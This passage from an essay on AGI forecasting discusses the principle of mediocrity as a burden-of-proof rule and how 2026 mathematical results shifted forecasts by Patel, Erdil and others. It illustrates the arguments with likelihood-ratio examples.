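The principle of mediocrity is most useful as a rule about the burden of proof. If someone claims that only humans, or only brains, can be generally intelligent, it is fair to ask what humans or brains have that nothing else could have. A specific answer can be checked. Penrose names quantum processes, so physicists and neuroscientists can look for them. LeCun named errors that build up from word to word, so researchers could check whether newer models recover from their mistakes. But someone who says only that machines will never "really" think can keep saying so whatever researchers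 find.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) holds sceptics to a minimum standard, which is not to assume that human abilities have mysterious mechanisms that no machine could reproduce. Williams is sympathetic to sceptics who meet this standard. Their best arguments are about how fast AI will improve and how much it will change, not about whether machines could do what people do.

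A claim can be true before anyone can explain it, even if its proponents bear the burden of proof. In Kelvin's time, geologists had good evidence from rocks that the Earth was far older than 40 million years, and they were right, although they couldn't name the source of heat he had missed. A sceptic about AGI could similarly have evidence of a barrier before understanding it, for example if every known method stalled at the same point for decades. Without either evidence or a mechanism, the sceptic's failure to explain the barrier is a reason not to accept the claim that humans are unique, but it isn't a reason to think that engineers can build AGI.

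People who expect AGI soon also have a burden of proof. Williams starts from a different general rule, "Crazy things rarely happen", which gives a low prior to the largest and fastest transformation in history arriving within a few years. This rule doesn't contradict the principle of mediocrity, because it concerns the size of a change rather than whether humans are unique. But someone could quote either rule in almost any argument about AI, and neither has a perfect record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Anyone who had given it a 20% chance would have assigned the actual result nearly nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust default scepticism about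 AI somewhat less, though one question is a small test.

### What has changed people's minds

The principle of mediocrity has no implications for when AGI will arrive. If humans are typical and AGI can be built, it could arrive in 2027 or in 2400. Most of the prominent changes of mind in late 2026 were about dates, so the people who changed their minds must have been relying on something else.

In July 2025, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. By 13 November 2026, he expected superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year, he would still have said it was most of a decade away or more.

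A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

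Patel's argument from mathematics to superintelligence also assumes that AI research resembles the sort of mathematics that AI does well. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and a long list of proofs may not give them that understanding. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can measure. Patel argues that if AI can make many such improvements quickly, the resulting models will be better at everything else too.

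Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of making AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that some measures would suit any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also concedes that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor.

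Likelihood ratios make it easier to see where someone could disagree. Suppose AI's mathematical results raise a person's probability for superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 60%. Their odds have gone from 1:4 to 3:2, so they have treated the results as six times as probable if superintelligence is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Lambert (2026) would presumably choose a much smaller ratio, even if they agreed on the results. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert expects models to be superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but doesn't think this will make them dramatically different in nature. On that view, superb results on well-defined problems are about as likely whether or not superintelligence is coming by 2030.

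Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer forecast. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that AI would be able to do literally everything people do in remote jobs by around 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. The two dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone, so they only roughly show how much his forecast has changed. In the November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep speeding up its own development without a growing supply of chips and data.

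In the 2025 interview, Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu said in advance what would count as strong evidence. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one big new ability about every three years, or for every thousandfold increase in computing power. Besiroglu also estimated that the economy could afford only three or four more tenfold increases before the cost became a sizeable share of world output, which would leave room for about one more big ability at that rate. But Besiroglu said it would be "a substantial update" if an AI could download an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam and play it to the end. In November 2026, Erdil expected that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027.

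Someone who expects a result should change their mind only a little if it happens, and much more if it doesn't. Suppose a person gives a 30% chance to full automation by 2035. They think AI has a 95% chance of beating any Steam game in 2027 if full automation will happen by 2035, and a 75% chance if it won't. Their 30% rises only to about 35% if AI succeeds, but falls to about 8% if it fails.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made a similar criticism of the many people who moved their forecasts forward after METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz thought they were right to expect faster progress but should have done so months earlier, since the AI companies had already described the speed of their own work, and asked what they had expected to find in a report from inside Anthropic. The report mostly confirmed what people who believed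 the companies already knew, though it was new evidence for anyone who had doubted them.
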